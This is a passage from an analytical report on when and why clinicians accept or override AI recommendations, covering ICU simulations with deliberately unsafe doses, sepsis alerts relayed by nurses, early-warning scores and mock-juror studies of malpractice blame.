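If seniors do override more in some settings, one possible reason is that they are more skilled. A more accurate doctor disagrees with the machine less often, and the machine is wrong in a larger share of those disagreements. In the eardrum study, the AI was right in about 81 per cent of its disagreements with professors and about 91 per cent of its disagreements with junior residents. Even if both groups had accepted all the right advice and none of the wrong, the professors' acceptance rate would have been about ten percentage points lower than the junior residents', compared with an actual gap of 14 points.

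Greater skill doesn't always explain why experienced clinicians resist machine advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 German dermatologists to judge 24 skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's opinion. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and moved less towards its advice. Yet without it, those with more than five years' experience were about as accurate as the rest (64.1 per cent correct against 63.5 per cent). Overall, the dermatologists corrected only 10 per cent of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and kept 86 per cent of their right answers when it was wrong.

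Confidence may matter more than skill in such cases. The four Barrett's experts were consistently more confident than the other endoscopists, but only three percentage points more accurate. An invented example shows how the acceptance rates in the eardrum study could arise even if rank affected acceptance only through confidence. Suppose doctors of every rank accept the machine's advice in 60 per cent of disagreements when they feel sure of their own answer and in 90 per cent when they don't. If professors feel sure in 80 per cent of disagreements and junior residents in a third, professors will accept the advice 66 per cent of the time and junior residents 80 per cent.

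Confidence does harm only when it is misplaced. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Caplin and colleagues in which how much people of equal ability benefited from AI depended on how well they judged their own ability.

Senior clinicians may also see the machine as a threat to their status, but the evidence for this is thin. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) cites research suggesting that junior clinicians benefit from assertive guidance, while experts prefer suggestions that respect their autonomy. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a few people who rated experts commented that choosing to consult an AI could look like inexperience or uncertainty. Some saw an AI that ran automatically as a safeguard. A professor might reasonably fear looking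 inexperienced or uncertain, but a few comments aren't enough to show that such fears change diagnoses.

The last possibility is that seniors have had less *practice with the tool*. In the lung clot study, radiologists rejected nearly 30 per cent of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12 per cent by the second. If seniors use new software less than juniors do, they may still be at the early, sceptical stage. They may also distrust new software because of bad experiences with older detection software. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports a senior radiologist's comment that many colleagues had had such experiences.

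But more practice doesn't always lead to more acceptance. The radiologists who disagreed most with the lung clot AI rejected about 65 per cent of its flags at first and about 30 per cent by the second year, but about half by the fifth. A falling rejection rate is an improvement only if the flags are right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't say whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was reliable or had stopped checking it.

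### Data that would tell the reasons apart

Years of service tend to bring skill, confidence, status and habits all at once, so a comparison of professors with residents can't separate them. Researchers would need to measure or vary each one:

| Explanation | What to record or vary | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Accuracy without advice, on a separate set of cases | Seniors and juniors with equal accuracy override equally often |
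| Confidence | Confidence in each answer before the advice appears | Among equally accurate people, the more confident override more, whatever their rank |
| Status | Whether colleagues will see the decision, assigned at random | Seniors override more when colleagues will see it than in private |
| Practice | Number of cases already read with the tool | Seniors and juniors with equal practice override equally often |

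Researchers should run each comparison separately for right and wrong advice, because greater skill ought to reduce acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice, whereas misplaced confidence or wounded pride would reduce both.

Studies need to measure a person's general seniority separately from how much of a specific task they have done. *Friend or Foe*, a field study of staff who assign codes to medical charts, makes this distinction. A professor who now spends most of the week teaching may have read fewer eardrum images this year than a resident.

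Asking people why they changed their minds can help too. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave a reason for each change they made after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes the output showed them something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted the AI more than themselves. Researchers could also ask people why they overrode the AI, although people don't always know. In interviews, the Barrett's endoscopists often said only that the AI's advice "did not feel right".

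Computer logs can show whether someone considered the advice. The lung clot software recorded when a radiologist hovered the cursor over the image it had flagged. Radiologists who did so for about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the AI most often, in 91 per cent of cases. Those who hardly ever looked and those who looked most often both agreed in 81 per cent. The same override rate can therefore come from ignoring the AI or from checking it closely, and only close checking is a sign of skill.

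### Experience without rank

The participants in the reader experiments worked alone. Differences between senior and junior participants can therefore reflect what they have learned, how sure they feel and how they see themselves, but not pressure from a senior colleague in the room. A junior resident who accepts the machine's diagnosis in 80 per cent of disagreements when alone might accept it far less often after hearing a professor dismiss it.

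Years of experience are also an imperfect guide to rank. In the Swedish study, 11 of the 34 people with at least 11 years of clinical work were still training to be general practitioners. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* set the boundary between junior and senior physicians at five years, which would class some British registrars as senior.

The lung clot study took place within a real hierarchy, where residents or fellows often wrote a preliminary interpretation and an attending signed the final report. But the published agreement rates cover only the attending's signed diagnosis. If a resident accepted the AI's flag and the attending then rejected it, the data would include the attending's override but not the resident's decision. On a ward, a junior who doubts the machine can also ask a senior for help, which participants in the reader experiments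 could not do.

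## Machine advice in bedside teams

A doctor at the bedside can ask a senior for help before acting on a machine's advice, and a nurse can argue for or against it. Researchers at Imperial College London included both possibilities in the experiment reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*.

### A ward round with two dangerous recommendations

Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each reviewed six simulated patients with sepsis. The room contained a mannequin that they could examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a screen for the AI. A researcher played the bedside nurse. For each patient, the physician:

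1. assessed the patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure;
2. rated their confidence and said whether they wanted help from a senior, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves;
3. saw the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation, and rated how far they agreed;
4. chose the doses again and repeated the answers about confidence and help;
5. said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

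The last question separates disagreement from alarm, because a physician may prefer a slightly different dose without thinking the AI's dose dangerous.

The AI was fictitious. The researchers wrote a safe and an unsafe recommendation for each patient, and specialists outside the experiment checked that the cases were credible. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The first was always safe, to build some trust in the system. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, an earlier version of the paper, list all the doses. Three of the six patients show how far apart the two recommendations were:

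| Patient | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 84 with a urinary infection and low blood pressure | Noradrenaline 0.09, fluid 70 | Noradrenaline 0.75, fluid 5 |
| Man of 63 after surgery for a perforated colon, already on noradrenaline at 0.34 | Noradrenaline 0.38, fluid 236 | Noradrenaline 0, fluid 20 |
| Woman of 33 with infected, leaking heart valves | Noradrenaline 0.02, fluid 30 | Noradrenaline 0.47, fluid 278 |

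(Noradrenaline is in micrograms per kilogram per minute and fluid in millilitres per hour.)

### Stopping the dose or asking a senior

The physicians stopped the unsafe dose in 63 of 76 trials (83 per cent). In another seven they asked for senior help instead, so they did one or the other in 92 per cent of trials. They also stopped 29 per cent of the safe doses.

The paper's abstract compares the 92 per cent with the 29 per cent. This makes the physicians look better than it should, because only the first figure includes requests for help, and they also asked for help after 36 per cent of the safe recommendations. Leaving requests for help out of both figures gives the fair comparison, which is 83 per cent with 29 per cent.

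Counting a request for help as a success assumes that the senior would have rejected the dose. The seniors in the experiment stopped 83 per cent of unsafe doses themselves. If the seniors these physicians called did equally well in the seven extra trials, the total would be about 91 per cent, so the assumption makes little difference here. It could matter more on a real ward, where a junior might phone a senior and present the AI's dose as their own plan.

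Juniors, defined as physicians with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79 per cent of the unsafe doses and seniors 83 per cent, a difference that was not significant. With roughly equal numbers of juniors and seniors, these rates can't produce an overall figure of 83 per cent, so at least one of the three must be slightly wrong. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases and seniors in 28 per cent. Juniors stopped or sought help with 94 per cent of the unsafe doses and seniors 91 per cent.

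The juniors only had to say yes to a researcher's question to ask for help, without waking a consultant or explaining why they couldn't manage alone. The 70 per cent therefore shows how often they wanted help, and they might ask for it much less often on a night shift.

Many of them also wanted help before the AI had recommended anything. Across all physicians, requests for help rose from 40 per cent before the advice appeared to 57 per cent after unsafe advice. A junior who wants a senior to look at most patients will sometimes show the senior an unsafe dose without having noticed that it is unsafe. But the rise suggests that some physicians also asked for help because the recommendation seemed odd.

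A physician could refuse to let the AI give a noradrenaline dose of 0.75 and still prescribe more than they had first intended. Noradrenaline prescriptions changed by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although fluid prescriptions changed less after unsafe advice (40 millilitres an hour, against 80 after safe advice). The weight of advice, which is how far physicians moved from their first dose toward the AI's as a share of the gap between the two, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

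In the case of the 84-year-old woman, unsafe advice clearly affected what the group as a whole prescribed, but it had no apparent effect among physicians who did not want help. The physicians most influenced by the advice tended to be those who asked for a senior colleague. On a ward where no senior colleague was available, they would lose that protection.

### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for only 19 of the 38. These 19 looked at the AI screen about 37 per cent more often when the advice was unsafe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself, according to Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The physicians did not look noticeably more at the explanations, though the group was too small to rule out a difference.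 How much they looked at the explanations was unrelated to how useful they said the explanations were.

The physicians also didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The researchers took this as a sign that nobody was trying to work out why the AI had gone wrong. But a physician who has just examined an 84-year-old and chosen a small dose of noradrenaline hardly needs the chart again to reject a dose eight times the sensible one. Subtler mistakes would better test whether physicians check.

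### A nurse with three arguments

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse, a confederate, then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. If the physician had stopped the dose, the nurse first asked, "But hasn't this AI seen thousands more patients than we have?" The nurse then asked what the point of new technology was if the staff didn't make the most of it, and finally how vulnerable they would be if something went wrong and the family learned that they had gone against the AI. If the physician had let the dose through, the nurse used the same three subjects to argue for stopping it.

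Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both juniors, had stopped an unsafe dose and now let it through.

The paper gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 103 per cent for the share of physicians who did not change their minds. More than 100 per cent is impossible. The usual formula for such intervals adds and subtracts the same margin on both sides, which works badly when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent and the sample is small. An exact interval avoids this problem by finding the true rates that could plausibly have produced two changes of mind among 38 physicians. The upper limit is the rate *p* at which two or fewer changes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

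(1 − *p*)³⁸ + 38*p*(1 − *p*)³⁷ + 703*p*²(1 − *p*)³⁶ = 0.025

The upper limit is about 17.7 per cent. The lower limit, at which two or more changes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, is 0.6 per cent. The nurse's arguments might therefore sway anywhere from fewer than one physician in a hundred to more than one in six.

Two of 38 also slightly understates the risk, because some of the 38 had already accepted the unsafe dose and could not be talked into it. If they accepted it at the same rate as in the experiment as a whole, about 32 had made the right decision, and two of 32 is about 6 per cent. The other six or so heard a nurse correctly urge them to stop the AI, but none of them stopped it. Six is too few for a firm conclusion, but a hospital that relies on nurses to catch doctors' mistakes should find this at least as worrying as the two juniors who were talked out of a correct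 decision.

Two people picked at random from the 17 juniors and 21 seniors would both be juniors about 19 per cent of the time, so a pair of juniors is weak evidence that juniors are easier to sway.

The most important limitation is that the nurse ranked below the physician. The physicians could dismiss the nurse's arguments without risking a bad assessment or their jobs, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a consultant endorsed the AI's dose. In Sydor's simulation, about 60 per cent of residents gave a forbidden transfusion when an attending told them to, even though no software had recommended it. The tasks were very different, but the contrast is reason enough not to use 5 per cent as an estimate of a senior's influence.

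Researchers could test this in the same room by randomly choosing whether a nurse or a consultant speaks the three lines. If a consultant swayed 20 per cent of physicians and a nurse swayed 5 per cent, the study would need about 75 physicians in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Only physicians who had first stopped the dose would count towards that number.

The simulation also gave the nurse less control over the dose than nurses usually have. Intensive care physicians normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the bedside nurse adjusts the drug to reach it. Under that arrangement, a nurse who agreed with the AI could move the dose partway towards its recommendation without having to persuade anyone.

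### A recommendation the whole trauma team can see

A trauma team has many members and very little time, unlike the physicians in the Imperial experiment, who had only one colleague in the room and no time pressure. At Children's National Hospital in Washington, a surgical fellow or senior resident leads the team jointly with an emergency physician. A junior surgical resident examines the injured child and reports aloud, while nurses measure vital signs and put in IV lines. An attending surgeon may join for the most severe injuries.

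Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, designed a display for such teams. It collects the child's injuries and vital signs as they come in and highlights abnormal ones. One version also recommends whether to give blood or operate on the brain. Physicians who helped with the design wanted the whole team to see the display, so that everyone would have the same information.

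The researchers then tested the system online with 35 clinicians from six health systems, each working alone. Participants heard 12 recorded cases based on real patients and could answer until 30 seconds after each recording ended. Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?* reports that they were right in 55.8 per cent of decisions without support, 56.3 per cent with the information alone and 64.4 per cent with information and recommendations. The recommendations were right 75 per cent of the time, so participants, who had not been told how accurate the system was, would have done better by following every one.

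It is less clear that the recommendations caused the improvement. They appeared only when the recording ended, after most participants had given their final answer. Those early answers were right 64 per cent of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55 per cent in the cases with information alone, although the recommendations could not yet have influenced them. Part of the gap arises because anyone who later corrected a wrong answer is not counted in the early group. But participants changed only 15 answers from wrong to right after a correct recommendation appeared, too few to explain the whole gap. The direct comparison between the two versions of the display also showed no statistically significant difference.

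Participants who saw a recommendation after answering seem to have used it sensibly. They switched to it in 15 of 66 decisions (23 per cent) when they had been wrong and the recommendation was right, and in 2 of 31 (6 per cent) when they had been right and the recommendation was wrong. With so few switches to wrong advice, the difference could be due to chance.

Several participants felt normative pressure to follow the display, worrying that a different plan might make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble. A surgical resident gave a reason closer to informational influence, saying "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says" because it had presumably learned from the best standard of care, but admitted to having no idea how accurate it was. Another resident expected to manage disagreements with the AI because doctors already disagree with test results. An attending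 surgeon knew how colleagues had trained and so trusted their recommendations, but did not have the same confidence in the AI.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested individuals, so these comments are predictions about teams, not observations. The fear is plausible, though, because a shared display makes an override public. A leader can ignore a recommendation that appears only on their own phone without anyone knowing, but if it appears on the wall, a nurse can point to it and ask why the team isn't giving blood. This visibility helps the nurse speak up, but it may also make the leader reluctant to override a wrong recommendation.

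Timing could add to the pressure. In about half of decisions, participants gave a first answer after the ambulance report and the first vital signs, before they heard the examination findings. A team leader who decides that early will often have announced a plan before the recommendation appears, and would have to reverse it in front of everyone. Researchers could measure this in a simulation by showing the same recommendation to the leader alone in some sessions and to the whole team in others, then counting how often leaders changed their plans and how often others questioned them.

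For *Beyond Decision Making*, Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 interviews with trauma team members and videos of 12 real resuscitations. They found that agency, meaning the power to act and to shape what happens next, can shift between team members during an emergency. A study of overrides in trauma therefore has to record who was directing care when the advice appeared, because job titles at the start of the resuscitation may not show this. The researchers also compare decision-support software with clinical guidelines and suggest that the software may influence how clinicians learn to look at a patient.

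### Nurses who relay the machine's alerts

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, software called Sepsis Watch sends its advice to rapid response nurses, who cannot act on it alone. Duke Health says the software estimates every five minutes which emergency department patients have sepsis or are likely to develop it, using 86 variables from the patient's record. The nurses began reviewing the results on an app in November 2018, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*. The nurse contacts the emergency physician in charge of the patient, and together they dismiss the alert, put the patient on a watch list or start treatment.

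The nurses had less authority than the doctors and knew less about the patients. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the nurses responded to alerts without seeing the patients, and emergency physicians complained about losing professional discretion. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that doctors sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion. Dina Sarro, who helped to lead the nurses, said that when doctors asked why the software had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

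A nurse who raises her own concern can describe what she saw. Sarro had not examined the patient, yet she had to defend the machine's conclusion to a doctor who could see the patient. The doctor had little reason to be persuaded, and Sarro still faced the social consequences of interrupting.

*Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, documents how the nurses made the system work anyway. They managed the difference in rank between themselves and the doctors and thought carefully about how to present a risk score. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they used what they knew of the team's schedules, gauged the physicians' mood by asking how they were, and drew on their own clinical expertise. In *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, Elish reports that several doctors told her it was best to avoid the terms "AI" and "machine learning" with other doctors and to say "predictive analytics"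 instead.

This is good evidence of how alerts reach doctors, but it doesn't show how often the nurses' efforts changed a decision. Elish also co-wrote a paper about the system, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), with members of the Duke team. Working with them probably improved her access, but it would also be useful to have outsiders count the calls and responses.

A count of how often clinical teams act on machine alerts has to include the alerts that nurses never pass on. Suppose the software produces 100 alerts, a nurse judges 40 of them worth a call, and the doctor acts on 30. The doctor has acted on 75 per cent of the alerts the nurse relayed, but only 30 per cent of all alerts. A hospital that reported only the first figure would credit the software for the nurse's judgement. If a different nurse persuaded the doctor to act on only 15 of the same 40 alerts, the lower figure would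 not mean that the software was less accurate.

### When an alert becomes an order

Nurses at Duke used an alert to persuade doctors, but in other hospitals an alert can give someone grounds to overrule a nurse. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada with 14 years at his hospital. When an elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, a sepsis alert appeared, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, which might then collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without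 adding fluid.

The alert may have been right about sepsis. It warned of the disease, the protocol specified a treatment, and the charge nurse ordered it. A computer log might show only that staff responded to the alert and that the patient received no fluids. Researchers who classified this as a nurse overriding the AI would miss that Hart was disagreeing with the charge nurse about the treatment.

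His objection succeeded because a doctor happened to be within earshot. Until then, the alert had made it harder for him to speak up, because his reasonable clinical concern looked like disobedience. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams.

Another nurse in the article, Elven Mitchell, who works in intensive care in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that the care team still makes the decisions and that it tests and monitors the tools.

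Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health, found the alerts from a wearable sensor too vague to act on. When she and other nurses asked questions, she felt managers saw them as resistant to technology. She could insist on a formal discussion because she was a union representative and the contract allowed it. A nurse acting alone on her doubts would not have had that option. The hospital dropped the sensor after a trial of about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

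We can't tell from these accounts how common such conflicts are. The article is about friction between nurses and AI, and a nurse who had resisted a correct alert would be less likely to volunteer the story. No one can know whether fluids would have harmed Hart's patient. But the cases do show how an alert can pass through a protocol and a chain of command before it reaches the person who has to act on it.

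### A reason to call, or one more thing to obey

An early-warning score adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure. When the total reaches a threshold, a protocol sets out what staff must do. *Why the Emergency Department and Everyone Else Loves Checklists*, from University of Utah Health, describes a sepsis score that triggers an alert and a series of actions. The emergency department there had to adapt the system because the version for hospital wards would not work in its setting.

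An early-warning score can make it easier for a nurse to call a senior doctor. If a protocol tells nurses to call the attending whenever the score reaches 5, a nurse who calls at three in the morning can say "her score is 7" without claiming to know better than the doctor who saw the patient earlier. The number gives the attending some information, and the rule makes the call less socially risky because everyone knows the nurse had to make it.

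Whether the score helps depends on what the nurse already thinks:

| Nurse's own view | Score | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | High | Supports the nurse's concern and justifies a call |
| Worried | Low | Gives the nurse or the doctor a reason to dismiss the concern |
| Not worried | High | Requires a call or a treatment the nurse doesn't believe in |
| Not worried | Low | Changes little |

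Hospitals can easily overlook cases where a nurse follows a low score and decides not to call, because the score doesn't set off an alert and nobody records the decision. Yet nurses often notice things the software does not measure. Mitchell told Scientific American that he can sometimes see that a patient is doing badly when "it doesn't show in the labs, and it doesn't show on the monitor". In the same article, the health policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer points out that models working from medical records lack information such as how patients walk or answer questions.

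A count of calls can therefore be misleading. In this invented example, a hospital introduces a score with a mandatory call, and the same kinds of patients arrive each month before and after:

| | Patients | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse worried, high score | 60 | 30 | 55 |
| Nurse worried, low score | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Nurse not worried, high score | 80 | 0 | 75 |
| **Total** | **180** | **50** | **142** |

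Calls have almost tripled, but nurses made more than half of them only because of the rule, so the hospital could be wrong to announce that its nurses have become much more willing to speak up. When nurses are worried, they call more often than before if the score matches their concern, but less often if it doesn't. Researchers can see this only if they ask nurses how worried they are before the score appears.

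An attending who takes 75 mandatory calls a month from nurses who are not worried may also start to give less attention to every call, including the 55 in which the nurse and the score agree. A nurse could help by saying whether she is worried herself, for instance "the score is high, but she looks well to me" or "the score is high, and I don't like the look of her". Researchers who record the calls should note whether the nurse gave her own opinion or only the score.

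The protocol's requirements matter as much as the score. Harborview, a hospital that changed its sepsis protocol in 2019, gave nurses standing orders that let them take blood for tests and put in an intravenous line without first asking a doctor. *The race to identify sepsis early*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports that the nurses then page a specialist nurse, who is available day and night and often telephones or comes to the bedside to discuss their concerns. A nurse who suspects sepsis can start the tests without persuading anyone of higher rank, and the conversation gives her a chance to mention anything the alert missed.

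*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) similarly argues that AI software for sepsis should support the steps that lead up to a diagnosis and leave the final decision to the physician. An alert prompting Hart to take blood and check the patient's kidneys would have given him an occasion to report the dialysis catheter before anyone ordered fluids.

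## Blame and reputation after an override

When Adam Hart, a nurse, refused to give a patient the fluids that a sepsis protocol required, he risked being blamed largely regardless of whether he was right. If the patient had died, her record would have shown that he had followed neither the alert nor the protocol. Clinicians who expect to answer for such a record may follow machine advice that they believe is wrong.

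A simple model separates the fear of blame from the belief. Suppose a radiologist thinks that a spot on a scan has probability *p* of being cancer. Dismissing the spot costs the radiologist *B* in blame if it turns out to be cancer. Ordering another scan costs *F* in time, complaints and reputation, whatever the spot turns out to be. A radiologist who cared only about these costs would order the scan when

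*p* × *B* > *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/*B*

A software flag can change a radiologist's decision in two ways. It raises *p* if the radiologist treats it as evidence, which is informational influence. It raises *B* if missing a cancer that the software marked looks worse than missing one that nobody saw. This is normative influence, and it can change the decision even if the radiologist's estimate of *p* stays the same.

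### What mock jurors decided

Bettelheim's Axios report of 23 November 2026 on doctors who disagree with AI draws mainly on an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge a radiologist being sued by a patient or family. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality that led to the patient's death.

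AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results in detail. The researchers randomly assigned 652 people to five versions of the brain case and 682 to five versions of the chest case, which involved lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the plaintiff, meaning they decided that the radiologist had not met the duty of care.

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
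|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist contradicted a correct AI, the share of jurors who found against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher than with no AI in the brain case and 14 points higher in the lung case. With roughly 130 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 5 to 28 points for the brain case and 3 to 24 for the lung case, so the penalty is probably real but its size is uncertain. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, jurors were not significantly more lenient than with no AI, unless they were also told how rarely the AI was wrong when it reported no abnormality.

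Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic and are kinder to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the jurors who heard that half of the AI's flags were wrong, although the drop in the lung case was under six points and could be due to chance. It fits less well for the jurors who heard that only 1 per cent of the AI's all-clears were wrong, because that is very reliable. They may have reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if even such a good program missed it.

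A radiologist's lawyer might cite a more striking figure from real screening. In the Swedish breast screening trial, about 93 per cent of the women the AI flagged had no cancer that the service could find. But the lawyer would need the software's error rates. According to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association wants laws that make AI companies disclose performance data, and protection for clinicians when AI products harm patients.

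The jurors judged only cases in which the AI's flag was right and the patient was harmed. When a radiologist correctly overrides a false flag, there is no missed disease to sue over. The experiment therefore estimates the chance of losing a lawsuit after a wrong override, but provides little evidence about how risky overriding is in general.

Bettelheim reports few legal precedents, but cases are beginning to arrive. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion*.

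### A reading before the flag

The same research group then tested whether a radiologist could reduce the penalty. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read the brain bleed case, in which the radiologist overrode a correct AI flag. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it once before seeing the flag and again afterwards, 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) did.

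The second figure is close to the 56.3 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so the extra reading may remove most of the penalty. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit either for looking twice or for forming an opinion independently of the machine. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would show which mattered.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Baird on the incentive this penalty creates. He said that if a radiologist disagrees with AI and turns out to be wrong, "this will be used against you". The incentive leads to anxiety and unnecessary tests for patients.

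### Twenty years of mock verdicts

Researchers studied blame for ignoring a computer long before AI became common in radiology, though they looked at other kinds of doctor. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates judged doctors whose patients had done badly. Doctors who followed a computer aid against their own opinion were blamed less than doctors who had no aid, while those who defied it were blamed about as much as doctors without one. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates, but accurately predicted how harsh the undergraduates would be.

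Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, showed a filmed trial about suspected appendicitis to a national sample of American adults. Whether the doctor used an aid made no difference to the verdict. But among jurors who found the doctor liable, those who had seen the doctor override the aid's advice wanted a harsher punishment.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked the same question about treatment. In their scenarios, an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. American adults rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice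 Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

Both papers compare accepting the AI's advice with rejecting it. But a physician who rejects advice to give the standard dose also gives an unusual dose, which jurors might condemn whatever the AI advised. Comparing the published averages for physicians who gave the same dose, with the AI's support or against its advice, better isolates the effect of rejecting the advice.

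| Who judged | Standard dose, AI for | Standard dose, AI against | Unusual dose, AI for | Unusual dose, AI against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

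In 2020, American physicians scored 1.22 points better when the AI supported their choice of dose, whichever dose they gave. By 2023, the difference was 0.42 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop because the samples are large, but differences in how the two studies recruited and screened people might. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common, but so far the American figures suggest the opposite.

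The German physicians gave a colleague more credit for the AI's support when the dose was unusual (0.76 points) than when it was standard (0.24, not significant). Perhaps they thought a standard dose needed no further defence.

### When the flag stays on file

Verdicts can affect care only if doctors anticipate them. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this by changing what radiologists believed would be recorded while keeping the AI's advice the same. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In two later sessions, an invented AI labelled each image "normal" or "abnormal", and the experimenter said whether its results would stay in the patient's file.

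The AI was wrong on 12 images. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story, and analysed the other five.

| Session | Needless follow-up after a false flag | Missed cancer after a false all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result not kept | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |

The AI had most of its influence even when the radiologists thought nobody would keep its results. When they thought the results would be kept, each kind of error rose by about six points, but only the increase in needless follow-ups was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agreeing with the AI feels safer when its opinion is on record.

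This is the most direct evidence that a record of disagreement changes decisions, but it is slight. Five radiologists reading eight falsely flagged images make 40 readings, so the significant difference was about two of them. All five also co-authored the paper, although the researchers had deceived them about its purpose. But none of them could be sued over these X-rays, so the experiment may understate the effect of a real record.

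In the theoretical model of *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), physicians may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they worry about being liable. They may use it too much when liability is heavy, because the AI's maker then has a stronger reason to make it accurate.

### Patients who would rather have the scan

Patients can react to a disagreement between AI and a clinician before anyone knows who was right. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that a lung cancer screening scan had found a small nodule. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four versions of the results, rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6, and chose between an immediate further scan and a repeat scan in six months. The last column is calculated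 from the published counts.

| Radiologist advised | AI advised | Agreement with radiologist | Wanted the immediate scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | (No AI) | 4.57 | 37% |
| Wait | Wait | 4.55 | 37% |
| Wait | Scan now | 4.01 | 52% |
| Scan now | Wait | 4.63 | 64% |

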